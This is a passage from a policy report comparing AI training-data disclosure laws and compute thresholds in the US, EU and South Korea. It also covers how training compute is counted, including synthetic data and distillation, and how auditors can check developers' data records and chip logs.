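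AB 2013 works quite differently. Its disclosure rule, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces, applies each time a developer makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians, whether or not they pay. It covers anything released since the start of 2022. The developer must post documentation on its website with a high-level summary of its datasets, covering twelve topics:

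- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- **Size and type:** the number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers, and the kinds of data
- **Rights and privacy:** whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- **Preparation:** any cleaning or processing and its purpose, and any use of synthetic data
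- **Purpose and dates:** how the data serve the system's purpose, when the developer collected them, and when it first used them

AB 2013 exempts systems built only for security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems offered only to a federal body. It does not exempt small companies or open models. The law sets no penalty of its own, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

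California's AB 2013 and SB 53 can apply to different developers. The music generator trained with 10^24 FLOP that the European Commission treats as too narrow for its rules would need a data summary under AB 2013, which does not require a model to be general-purpose. Its developer would have no duties under SB 53. If a large company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only internally, SB 53 requires the company to assess the risks of that use, but AB 2013 does not apply until the company offers the model to the public.

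SB 53 and AB 2013 also treat modified models differently. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. AB 2013 requires it to provide a data summary for any fine-tuning that materially changes how a publicly available system works or performs, even if the fine-tuning uses very little compute. Under the EU's threshold of a third of the original model's compute, most such companies would have no data duty.

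Separating compute and data duties suits copyright and privacy, for which Heim and Koessler also rejected a compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation similarly argues that frontier laws should stay focused on models with exceptional capabilities and leave discrimination, surveillance and data misuse to other rules.

However, a developer can comply with both laws without disclosing that its training data are dangerous. If a developer trained a frontier model on detailed virology protocols, AB 2013 would require a general description of the data, but not a statement of whether they included anything hazardous. SB 53 would require a large developer to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not to explain which data gave it that ability. Neither law gives state officials the right to a confidential account of the dataset, even though biological weapons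 are the harm for which model size matters most.

### The lawsuit over AB 2013

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, has sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. Its main argument is that the law forces it to speak about how it builds Grok, in breach of the First Amendment. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. The company also calls the law too vague and argues that disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect.

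California's lawyers argue that the summaries are factual information about a product, so a less demanding test should apply. They say the information helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes a weakness in the argument about bias, since the law does not require developers to report on bias or measures against it.

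In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. He treated the required disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. In his order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

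According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for xAI would not by itself settle whether the law is constitutional. The district court has paused its proceedings during the appeal.

The outcome could nevertheless affect laws that use compute. The Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision makes it easier for governments to require factual disclosures from businesses. xAI wants the courts to limit that rule to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that this reasoning would call SB 53 and New York's frontier law into question, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar concerns among legal experts. A compute threshold in AB 2013 would mean fewer companies have to publish,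 but it would not answer xAI's objection. Grok 3 passed 10^26, so a threshold at that level would still have covered xAI.

### New York and Illinois

The original definition of a frontier model in New York's RAISE Act combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced this definition with California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

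Like SB 53, the Act has two tiers. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, the heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which must publish frameworks for managing risk and follow them. Developers must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. The Act does not require a summary of training data at any level of compute. It does give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the details of developers' duties may still change.

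Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The law uses California's threshold of 10^26. Large frontier developers need an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

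In Illinois, a developer's compute and revenue together trigger an audit of whether it complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. If a developer promises in its framework to filter its training data, the auditor may need to see evidence of the filtering, but the auditor has little reason to open the dataset if the framework does not mention data. Two companies with equally large models and similar data could therefore face quite different scrutiny, depending on what they wrote in their frameworks.

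### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets safety duties for operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold fixed by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Under the government's criteria, the system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of widely and seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights.

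A system that passes the Korean compute threshold has the duties only if it also meets the other criteria, whereas the EU's threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that the duties apply. Before training, developers can predict the amount of compute more easily than whether a system will meet those other criteria, so the Korean approach leaves them less certain about their duties while they are still collecting data.

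An operator covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article does not separately require the operator to document training data.

The Act instead addresses training data in Article 34, which covers "high-impact" AI, a category defined by uses such as medical care, hiring, lending and energy supply. Operators must have a plan to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and to give an overview of the training data, as far as is technically possible. The duty to explain training data can therefore apply to a small model that helps a bank decide on loans, but it does not apply to a chatbot trained with 10^26 FLOP unless someone uses it for a high-impact purpose.

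The Korean rule resembles the EU's Article 10, which also depends on use, but it concerns explanation more than data quality. Unlike California's law, Korea's Act does not require a public data summary for every generative system. The Korean government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### Proposals in Congress

No US federal statute ties data duties to a compute threshold, but one Senate bill would. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The bill's only criterion for an advanced AI system is more than 10^26 operations of training compute, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Developers of such systems would have to provide materials at the government's request,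 including training data.

Other proposals are closer to the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act also uses 10^26 but applies a revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers. California and New York apply that test only to the upper tier. The 10^26 figure is not settled at the federal level, where a dispute arose in November 2026 over using 10^25 instead.

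Three further bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as they stood on 4 December:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. Members of both parties introduced an earlier version in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
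- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It too would rely on independent organisations for testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

The comparison gives no compute figure for these bills and mentions no duty to document training data. The bills' audits and evaluations assess whether a model is safe. The SAFE AI Act might affect data, because it would let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", and training data are one such input. But Hashim and colleagues present this power as a way to slow the growth of AI capabilities, which is a different aim from tracing where data came from.

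Without waiting for these bills, a White House body called the SI Force has also asked frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

A separate bill covers training data. Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced it in February with the support of groups representing musicians, photographers, writers and actors. He first introduced the legislation in the House in 2024 as the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which would have required developers to send the US Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a system. That version had no compute threshold. Schiff has thus kept safety and data in separate bills, much as California has kept them in separate laws.

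### The laws and proposals compared

The table counts a data duty as triggered by compute only if the law requires it for models above a compute threshold. It leaves out data measures that developers choose to include in their own safety frameworks.

| Law or proposal | Compute figure (FLOP) | Added conditions | Data duties triggered by compute | Data duties regardless of compute | Status in December 2026 |
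|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23, indicative; 10^25 for systemic risk | Language, image or video generation at 10^23; presumption at 10^25 is rebuttable | Documentation, copyright policy and public summary; open models lose their exemption from documentation at 10^25 | Quality rules for data in high-risk systems | General-purpose duties in force; quality rules start in December 2027 |
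| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Powerful general models | None | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | None | None | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the upper tier | None | None; see AB 2013 | In force |
| California AB 2013 | None | Generative AI available to Californians | None | Public summary on twelve topics | In force; appeal pending |
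| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Upper tier for large developers | None | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Audits only for large developers | None; the audit covers the safety framework | None | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Most advanced technology; wide and serious effects | None | Plan to explain results, with an overview of training data, for high-impact uses | In force; fines delayed |
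| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | None | Training data on request | None | Bill |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Revenue test for all frontier developers | None in the state laws it largely follows | None in the state laws it largely follows | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | None given by Hashim and colleagues | Advanced or frontier models | None mentioned in the comparison | None mentioned in the comparison | Proposals |
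| Schiff's training-data bill | None in the 2024 version | Generative AI | None | Summary of copyrighted works, in the 2024 version | Bill |

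## Counting the operations, including those spent on synthetic data

A developer close to a compute threshold usually has to calculate its own total, and two honest developers could reach different totals for the same model. They might measure the training run differently or disagree about which computations to count. What to count matters especially when a developer uses synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models produce, because generating the data can take more compute than training a model on it.

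### Estimating from the chips and from the model

In the hardware-based method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%. Heim, of Heim and Koessler, co-wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

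The model-based method is the 6ND estimate, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta has published enough about that model to try the hardware-based method as well. Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million hours of work by H100 chips. That would keep 16,384 chips, the most Meta used for this run, busy for about 78 days. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta reached about 40% of that speed, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The calculation is:

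- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.11 × 10^11 × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second = 1.10 × 10^26 operations at full speed
- 1.10 × 10^26 × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based figure is about 16% higher, probably in part because 6ND omits the computation that grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation that includes it gives 4.06 × 10^25. The chip hours may also cover fine-tuning and time lost to failures, which Meta's count for the main run excludes.

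Utilisation is the least certain input. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would raise the Llama estimate to 5.5 × 10^25. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who used the peak speed for the wrong number format would misestimate the total by a factor of two. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

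The two methods are also not fully independent. Meta and NVIDIA calculate utilisation by counting the operations the model needs and dividing by the number the chips could have performed in the same time. A mistake in that count would carry over into the hardware-based estimate.

For mixture-of-experts models, N in the formula 6ND should include only the active parameters, those used for each token. This choice can decide which legal duties apply. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. It processed 17 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, 6ND gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using all 400 billion would incorrectly put the model above the threshold, at 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

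Since repeated text counts each time, a small dataset can also produce a large total. In one European Commission example, a model with 2.6 billion parameters processes 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. A model of the same size that processed 10 trillion different tokens once would use the same compute, but its developer would have far more data to document.

### The rules in the Joint Research Centre study

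A developer using either method still has to decide what to include. Erben and colleagues propose three rules for the AI Act's cumulative total.

The study's first rule is to count whatever compute contributes directly to the final model's parameters. A developer would count a computation if it updates those parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study makes inclusion the default because training techniques change too quickly for regulators to keep a complete list.

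The developer would then report both a hardware-based and a model-based estimate, and the regulator would use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For Llama 3.1 405B this is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which makes almost no difference when the estimates are this close.)

The evidence for this rule comes from 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both methods. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, their geometric mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. This does not show that the true figure lies between the two estimates, and if both methods omit the same computation, their mean will too. Developers who disclose this much may also keep better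 records than others.

Under the third rule, developers would not have to track smaller items in detail if together they made up less than 20% of the total. The 20% figure comes from rounding up the 18% error that remained after averaging. A regulator could still ask for figures on any technique that worried it.

This would save paperwork, but it could matter for a model near a threshold. If a model's true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer leaves out untracked work worth 19% of that, the reported figure would be 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because compute thresholds separate models by factors of ten.

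The European Commission's guidelines set a simpler standard. Providers may use any method whose result they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have met the accuracy standard.

### Whether generating synthetic data counts

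Using synthetic data takes computation at three stages: training the model that generates the data, running that model to produce the text, and training the new model on the result. Everyone counts the third stage, but people disagree about whether to count the first two.

Erben and colleagues would leave out both when the data are reusable. A developer can store such data and train many models on them, so they resemble a collection of human writing, which adds nothing to the total until a model trains on it. They also want a developer who generates data in-house to have the same total as one who buys them. And it is hard to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute.

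Recital 111 of the AI Act lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities whose compute counts toward a model's total, because developers use them to make the model more capable. If synthetic data generation did not count, a developer could shift compute from training to preparing better data and report a lower total for an equally capable model.

The European Commission requires providers to count the operations used to generate synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including operations used for samples they reject. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. Operations used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data do not count, since such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

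Rejected samples can account for most of the operations spent on synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes about six. If the generating model and the model being trained are the same size and the developer keeps every sample, generation takes a third as many operations as training on those tokens. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes more than three times as many operations as training on the samples kept.

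Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic and come from a model that has 200 billion active parameters and was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer kept one in ten of the generated tokens, so it had to generate 20 trillion to get those two trillion. Generating them took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than training the new model did.

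| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Records needed about the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues: leave out reusable data | 6 × 10^24 | Which model generated the data and when, to show that they did not depend on the new model's state |
| European Commission, if the data are public | 6 × 10^24 | Where the data are available |
| European Commission, if the data are private | 1.4 × 10^25 | The generating model's active parameters, and all tokens generated, including rejected ones |
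| Count the generating model's training as well | 3.4 × 10^25 | That model's own training compute, and the same for any model that generated data for it |

The last row is hypothetical. Erben and colleagues consider counting the operations used to train such helper models, but see no reliable way to work out what share to attribute to the new model.

Under the Commission's rule, keeping the synthetic data private puts this model above 10^25 FLOP. If the model is open, its provider then loses the exemption from technical documentation and has to keep a detailed account of its training data because of the compute it used to generate some of that data. The exclusion for public data applies no matter who published it, so the provider could apparently bring its total back down to 6 × 10^24 FLOP by releasing the synthetic dataset. Outsiders could then inspect that part of the data, but the model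 would be just as capable.

The finished dataset does not show how many samples were rejected, so the developer has to record that number during generation. The EU's public summary form does not require it.

A developer that generates data through another company's paid service may not know the size of the model it is using, and it cannot use the hardware-based method because the chips belong to the other company. If the developer generates data on its own training chips, the hardware total includes the operations spent on generation, but these can be difficult to separate from the rest if both run on the same chips at once.

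For models outside the systemic-risk tier, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. This appears to exclude synthetic data generation, which would then count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold but not the 10^23 one. A model trained with 8 × 10^22 FLOP on data that took 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate would therefore stay below the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

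### Distillation

When a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. Erben and colleagues do the same, provided the teacher no longer changes. But they count the compute the teacher uses during the student's training to supply a probability for each possible next token, because that is part of the training process.

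Running the teacher can take far more compute than training the student. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters uses 8 × 10^11 operations per token, while training a student with 8 billion uses 4.8 × 10^10, about a seventeenth as much. If the teacher instead generates ordinary text for the student to learn from later, the study treats that text as reusable synthetic data and does not count the operations used to generate it. Two similar ways of passing on the same abilities could therefore give very different totals. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data would reduce this difference.

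Leaving out the teacher model's training keeps the calculation manageable, but the student model may acquire abilities that took much more compute to develop than its total includes. It may also acquire knowledge from texts in the teacher's dataset that the student's developer never held.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 spent training on it. Erben and colleagues count both, because the moves were useful mainly for training that program at that stage. Language models' attempts at mathematics or coding problems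 would count for the same reason when the results are used to train the model.

Developers often use a separate reward model to score the attempts. The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train that model. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for scoring. They would also count the compute used to train a helper model if it and the main model improved each other during training.

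The study estimates that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for R1, a model built to reason at length, on the stages after pre-training. That is about the most compute the study would allow to go untracked. If the share had been slightly smaller, DeepSeek could have skipped a detailed count of the stages that most improved R1's reasoning.

### Merged models and discarded experiments

Developers can combine the parameters of several models into one. If they trained those models separately from a common starting point, Erben and colleagues count the shared training once and then add the compute each version used on its own. Three versions that each took a further 10^24 FLOP, starting from a model that took 4 × 10^24, would give a total of 7 × 10^24. If a developer averages several snapshots from a single training run, the only extra compute to add is the very small amount used for the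 averaging.

The answer is less clear when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. Suppose it combines ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because the combined model may mostly reuse abilities its parts already had, though they admit that developers could hide compute this way. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the model above the EU threshold. For data duties, the Commission's method makes more sense, since all ten models' datasets shaped the result.

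Most developers also run many experiments that do not end up in the final model. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out abandoned versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them, and Erben and colleagues agree. The Commission likewise leaves out work that helped only through the lessons people learned from it, such as a failed attempt to generate synthetic data that the developer discarded. A developer therefore counts the compute spent on the 90 samples rejected from a useful batch of 100, but not the compute spent on a batch that proved entirely useless.

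Some experiments determine what goes into the dataset. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta describes testing new data sources on a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model. Each test used 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new source, and by the 6ND estimate took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the main Llama 3.1 405B run. These tests would probably not count towards the final model's total, even though they helped Meta choose its data. Erben and colleagues also exclude data processing before training, so under their rules a developer can filter its dataset more thoroughly without moving closer to a threshold.

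### Small amounts of late training

Fine-tuning counts toward the total but often adds very little, because each token takes about as much compute as in pre-training and developers use far fewer of them. Fine-tuning can still have a large effect because the model already has a broad command of language and much of the knowledge it needs. A small set of similar examples can teach it which of its abilities to use and how to respond, whereas the effect of pre-training is spread over trillions of tokens on every subject.

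Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on synthetic data. The extra training took about 2% of the original compute. This was a single test, and the study notes that small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones. Meta had a similar result when it ended the training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with practice problems for the same test. The score improved by 24%, but the same method made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, apparently because it did not need the extra training.

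The compute can be even smaller. The research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers so that it would favour the better ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that such methods can improve particular abilities much more, including ones that matter for systemic risk.

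Small datasets that raise serious concerns, like the recruitment firm's job applications, may therefore add little to the total. For example, fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens of laboratory protocols takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original training run. An auditor concerned about biological weapons would want to see those protocols before almost anything else in the dataset. Under the study's third rule, a regulator could ask about the fine-tuning despite its small size, but would need some other way to find out about it.

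## What the data records contain and what an audit can check

Developers collect most of their training data months before they know how much compute training the model will take. If a developer starts keeping records only once a threshold applies to it, some of the information it has to record will already be lost.

### Crossing the threshold with the data already collected

Suppose a company plans to train an open model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the company expects to be exempt from technical documentation. It uses 4,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, which process about 2.6 million tokens a second and should finish in 66 days. The model is still improving on day 66, so the company decides to continue to 20 trillion tokens. On about the 73rd day the total passes 10^25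 FLOP, and the company now has to document where its training data came from and how it selected and filtered that data.

The company may have gathered much of the training text a year earlier. Since then, some of the websites have disappeared, and others have changed their terms of use or copyright notices. The company has probably deleted the documents its filters rejected. It will also have removed duplicates, so if the same article came from a news site, a blog and a public dataset, the remaining copy may be labelled with only one of those sources. Nobody can recover the other sources from the finished model, because its parameters contain no list of them.

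The company can still rebuild some of the record. It can recount its tokens, and it can rerun a filter if it kept the raw pages and the code. But it can't establish the wording of a website's copyright notice on the day of the crawl unless someone saved a copy. Saving the notice at the time takes almost no effort, so any developer whose plans bring it near a threshold has good reason to keep full records from the start.

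### Notifying in stages

The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission runs from the moment a provider knows that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues tried to work out when that is, using the little that developers have published about their schedules:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute it could use |
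| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Approximate parameters and amount of training data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and a better compute estimate |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | The compute actually used |

The study recommends a first notification when the developer allocates compute for training, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. Its summary puts the allocation three to four weeks before training, but its detailed timetable puts it days to two weeks before. By either date the developer has already assembled most of its data, so the first notification warns the regulator before training starts but comes too late to prompt good record-keeping.

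The first notification would contain the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind the compute estimate, including the size of the dataset. It would not list the data sources, but it would help an auditor later because the developer would have committed to figures before it had a reason to adjust them. The company in the example would have filed nothing before training, because its planned compute was under the threshold.

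Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating one model rather than commit to a single large run. For them, Erben and colleagues suggest notification when the developer adopts a training programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

The timing problem is worst for models that existed before the law. The EU gives providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and lets them leave gaps in the public summary if they explain the gaps. These gaps can carry over to newer models built on older ones. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, examined the summary for SmolLM3-3B, a small Hugging Face model. They describe it as a modification of an earlier model whose details the summary does not give. They assumed that the earlier model came out before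 the cut-off, but were unsure what the law requires in such a case. Readers may therefore learn only what data was used in the modification.

### What a useful record contains

A record is most useful when somebody else can test it. The table lists what a developer would need to keep for that purpose.

| Item | What the developer keeps | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web address, dataset name or supplier | Compare it with crawler logs or invoices |
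| Licence | The terms on the day of collection, and any copyright reservation | Check whether the terms allowed the use at that time |
| Collection date | Start and end of each crawl or delivery | Identify which version of a changing source the developer took |
| Filtering steps | Code, settings, and token counts before and after each filter | Rerun the filter on a sample |
| Mixture weights | Share of training tokens from each source | Check that the shares add up to the declared total |
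| Synthetic share | The generating model, and the samples kept and rejected | Recalculate the compute and trace the original data |
| Dataset version | A digital fingerprint of the files behind each model version | Confirm that nobody has changed the files since |

Mixture weights matter because a dataset's size on disk does not show how much the model learned from it. A 100-billion-token collection of books used four times in training supplies 400 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, or 2%. Developers choose these weights deliberately. In its Llama 3 paper, Meta reports a final mix of roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in many languages. Developers do not have to disclose the mix in the EU's public summary form, and the European Commission regards it as commercially sensitive.

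Several formats cover parts of this list. A datasheet is a set of written answers from a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what people should use it for. It can explain awkward choices well, but software cannot easily compare one datasheet with another. A data provenance card is shorter and puts facts such as the source, creator and licence into fixed fields, so a developer can combine the cards of hundreds of datasets and search them for a forbidden licence. Neither format records how a particular developer filtered a dataset or how much weight it had in training.

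The dataset report that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would cover the developer's whole data collection. Besides the sources and filtering, it would describe the size and composition of the datasets and any significant changes in the developer's data practices. The auditor would receive this information through a secure online platform. Companies that sell data would report too, so an auditor could compare a developer's list of purchases with the seller's list of customers.

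*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential national register that would hold the amount, type and provenance of a model's training data in the same entry as its parameters and compute. Having these figures together makes it possible to check one against another. Developers would register a model before release and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. To save work, they could update entries only for the most capable models in a family. That would leave out some changes that matter to a data audit, since a less capable version might have been fine-tuned on entirely different text.

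### Four measures beside the dataset report

Hausenloy and colleagues want reporting combined with four other measures, because a report contains only what the developer knows and chooses to write down.

Canary tokens are unique strings of characters that a publisher hides in sensitive documents. The publisher registers each string with an authority, which privately tells developers to scan for it and leave out any document that contains it. Searching for a known string takes much less work than trying to trace a model's behaviour back to individual texts. However, rewriting the document or copying only its main text may remove the marker, and a dishonest developer could delete the string and keep the document.

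Under mandatory filtering, a government safety agency would set the criteria and developers would run automated filters before training. The proposal favours language models as filters because they can classify text by its meaning, without a fixed list of rules. Running a large model over trillions of tokens is expensive, so the proposal suggests smaller, specialised models.

The other two measures concern access. Developers would protect their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect model parameters. For large purchases or sensitive kinds of data, companies that sell data would have to verify and record their customers' identities, as banks do. In the proposal's phased plan, the identity checks would start at the same time as reporting, and security would become compulsory at the same time as filtering.

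### Sampling the data and rerunning the filters

An auditor with access to the files can begin by drawing documents at random. At about 1,000 tokens per document, a dataset of 20 trillion tokens contains about 20 billion documents. A random sample of 100,000 is enough to estimate common features well. If 2% of the documents are news articles, the sample will usually give an estimate between 1.9% and 2.1%, which is accurate enough to test the composition the developer declared.

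Sampling is poor at finding rare material. Ten million tokens of laboratory protocols would be about 10,000 documents, or one in every two million, and the sample would have a 5% chance of including any of them. To find such material, the auditor has to search the whole collection, using canary tokens, fingerprints of known files or a classifier trained to recognise it.

An auditor can rerun a filter to check whether the developer did what it declared. The auditor applies the recorded code and settings to a sample of the raw pages and compares the result with the documents the developer kept. The auditor can then read some of the kept documents to see what the filter missed. If the developer has deleted its raw pages, only the second test is possible. Keeping raw pages can conflict with privacy law, which often favours deleting personal data early, so a developer might keep a small, restricted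 sample for audits and delete the rest.

### Checking the tokens against the chips

The compute implied by the number of tokens and parameters should match the hardware logs. Suppose the company in the example conceals its extra training and declares the 15 trillion tokens it originally planned. An auditor obtains the logs, which show 4,000 H100 chips running for 88 days.

- The declaration implies 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.
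- The logs imply 4,000 chips × 7.6 million seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second figure is a third higher than the first and on the other side of the threshold, but the difference proves little. Honest estimates by these two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the comparison that Erben and colleagues cite. The company could also explain the gap by claiming a utilisation of 30%, which is well within the normal range. The study would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has broken the rules, so this test alone would not catch the company if it hid 5 trillion tokens.

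The auditor can do better by measuring utilisation directly. If the company runs the same training code on the same cluster for an hour, the auditor can see that it processes about 2.6 million tokens a second. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 66 days, which leaves 22 days unexplained. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as hardware failures or another model using the chips, but each would leave traces in logs the auditor can request.

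An auditor can also compare the company's logs with its electricity supplier's bill, which is harder for the company to alter. Annex XI already requires providers to document known or estimated energy consumption. At 700 watts per chip, the chips alone would use about 5.9 million kilowatt-hours in 88 days and 4.4 million in 66.

All these checks concern quantity, so they would not reveal that the company had swapped licensed books for pirated ones.

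### Who can confirm the chip hours

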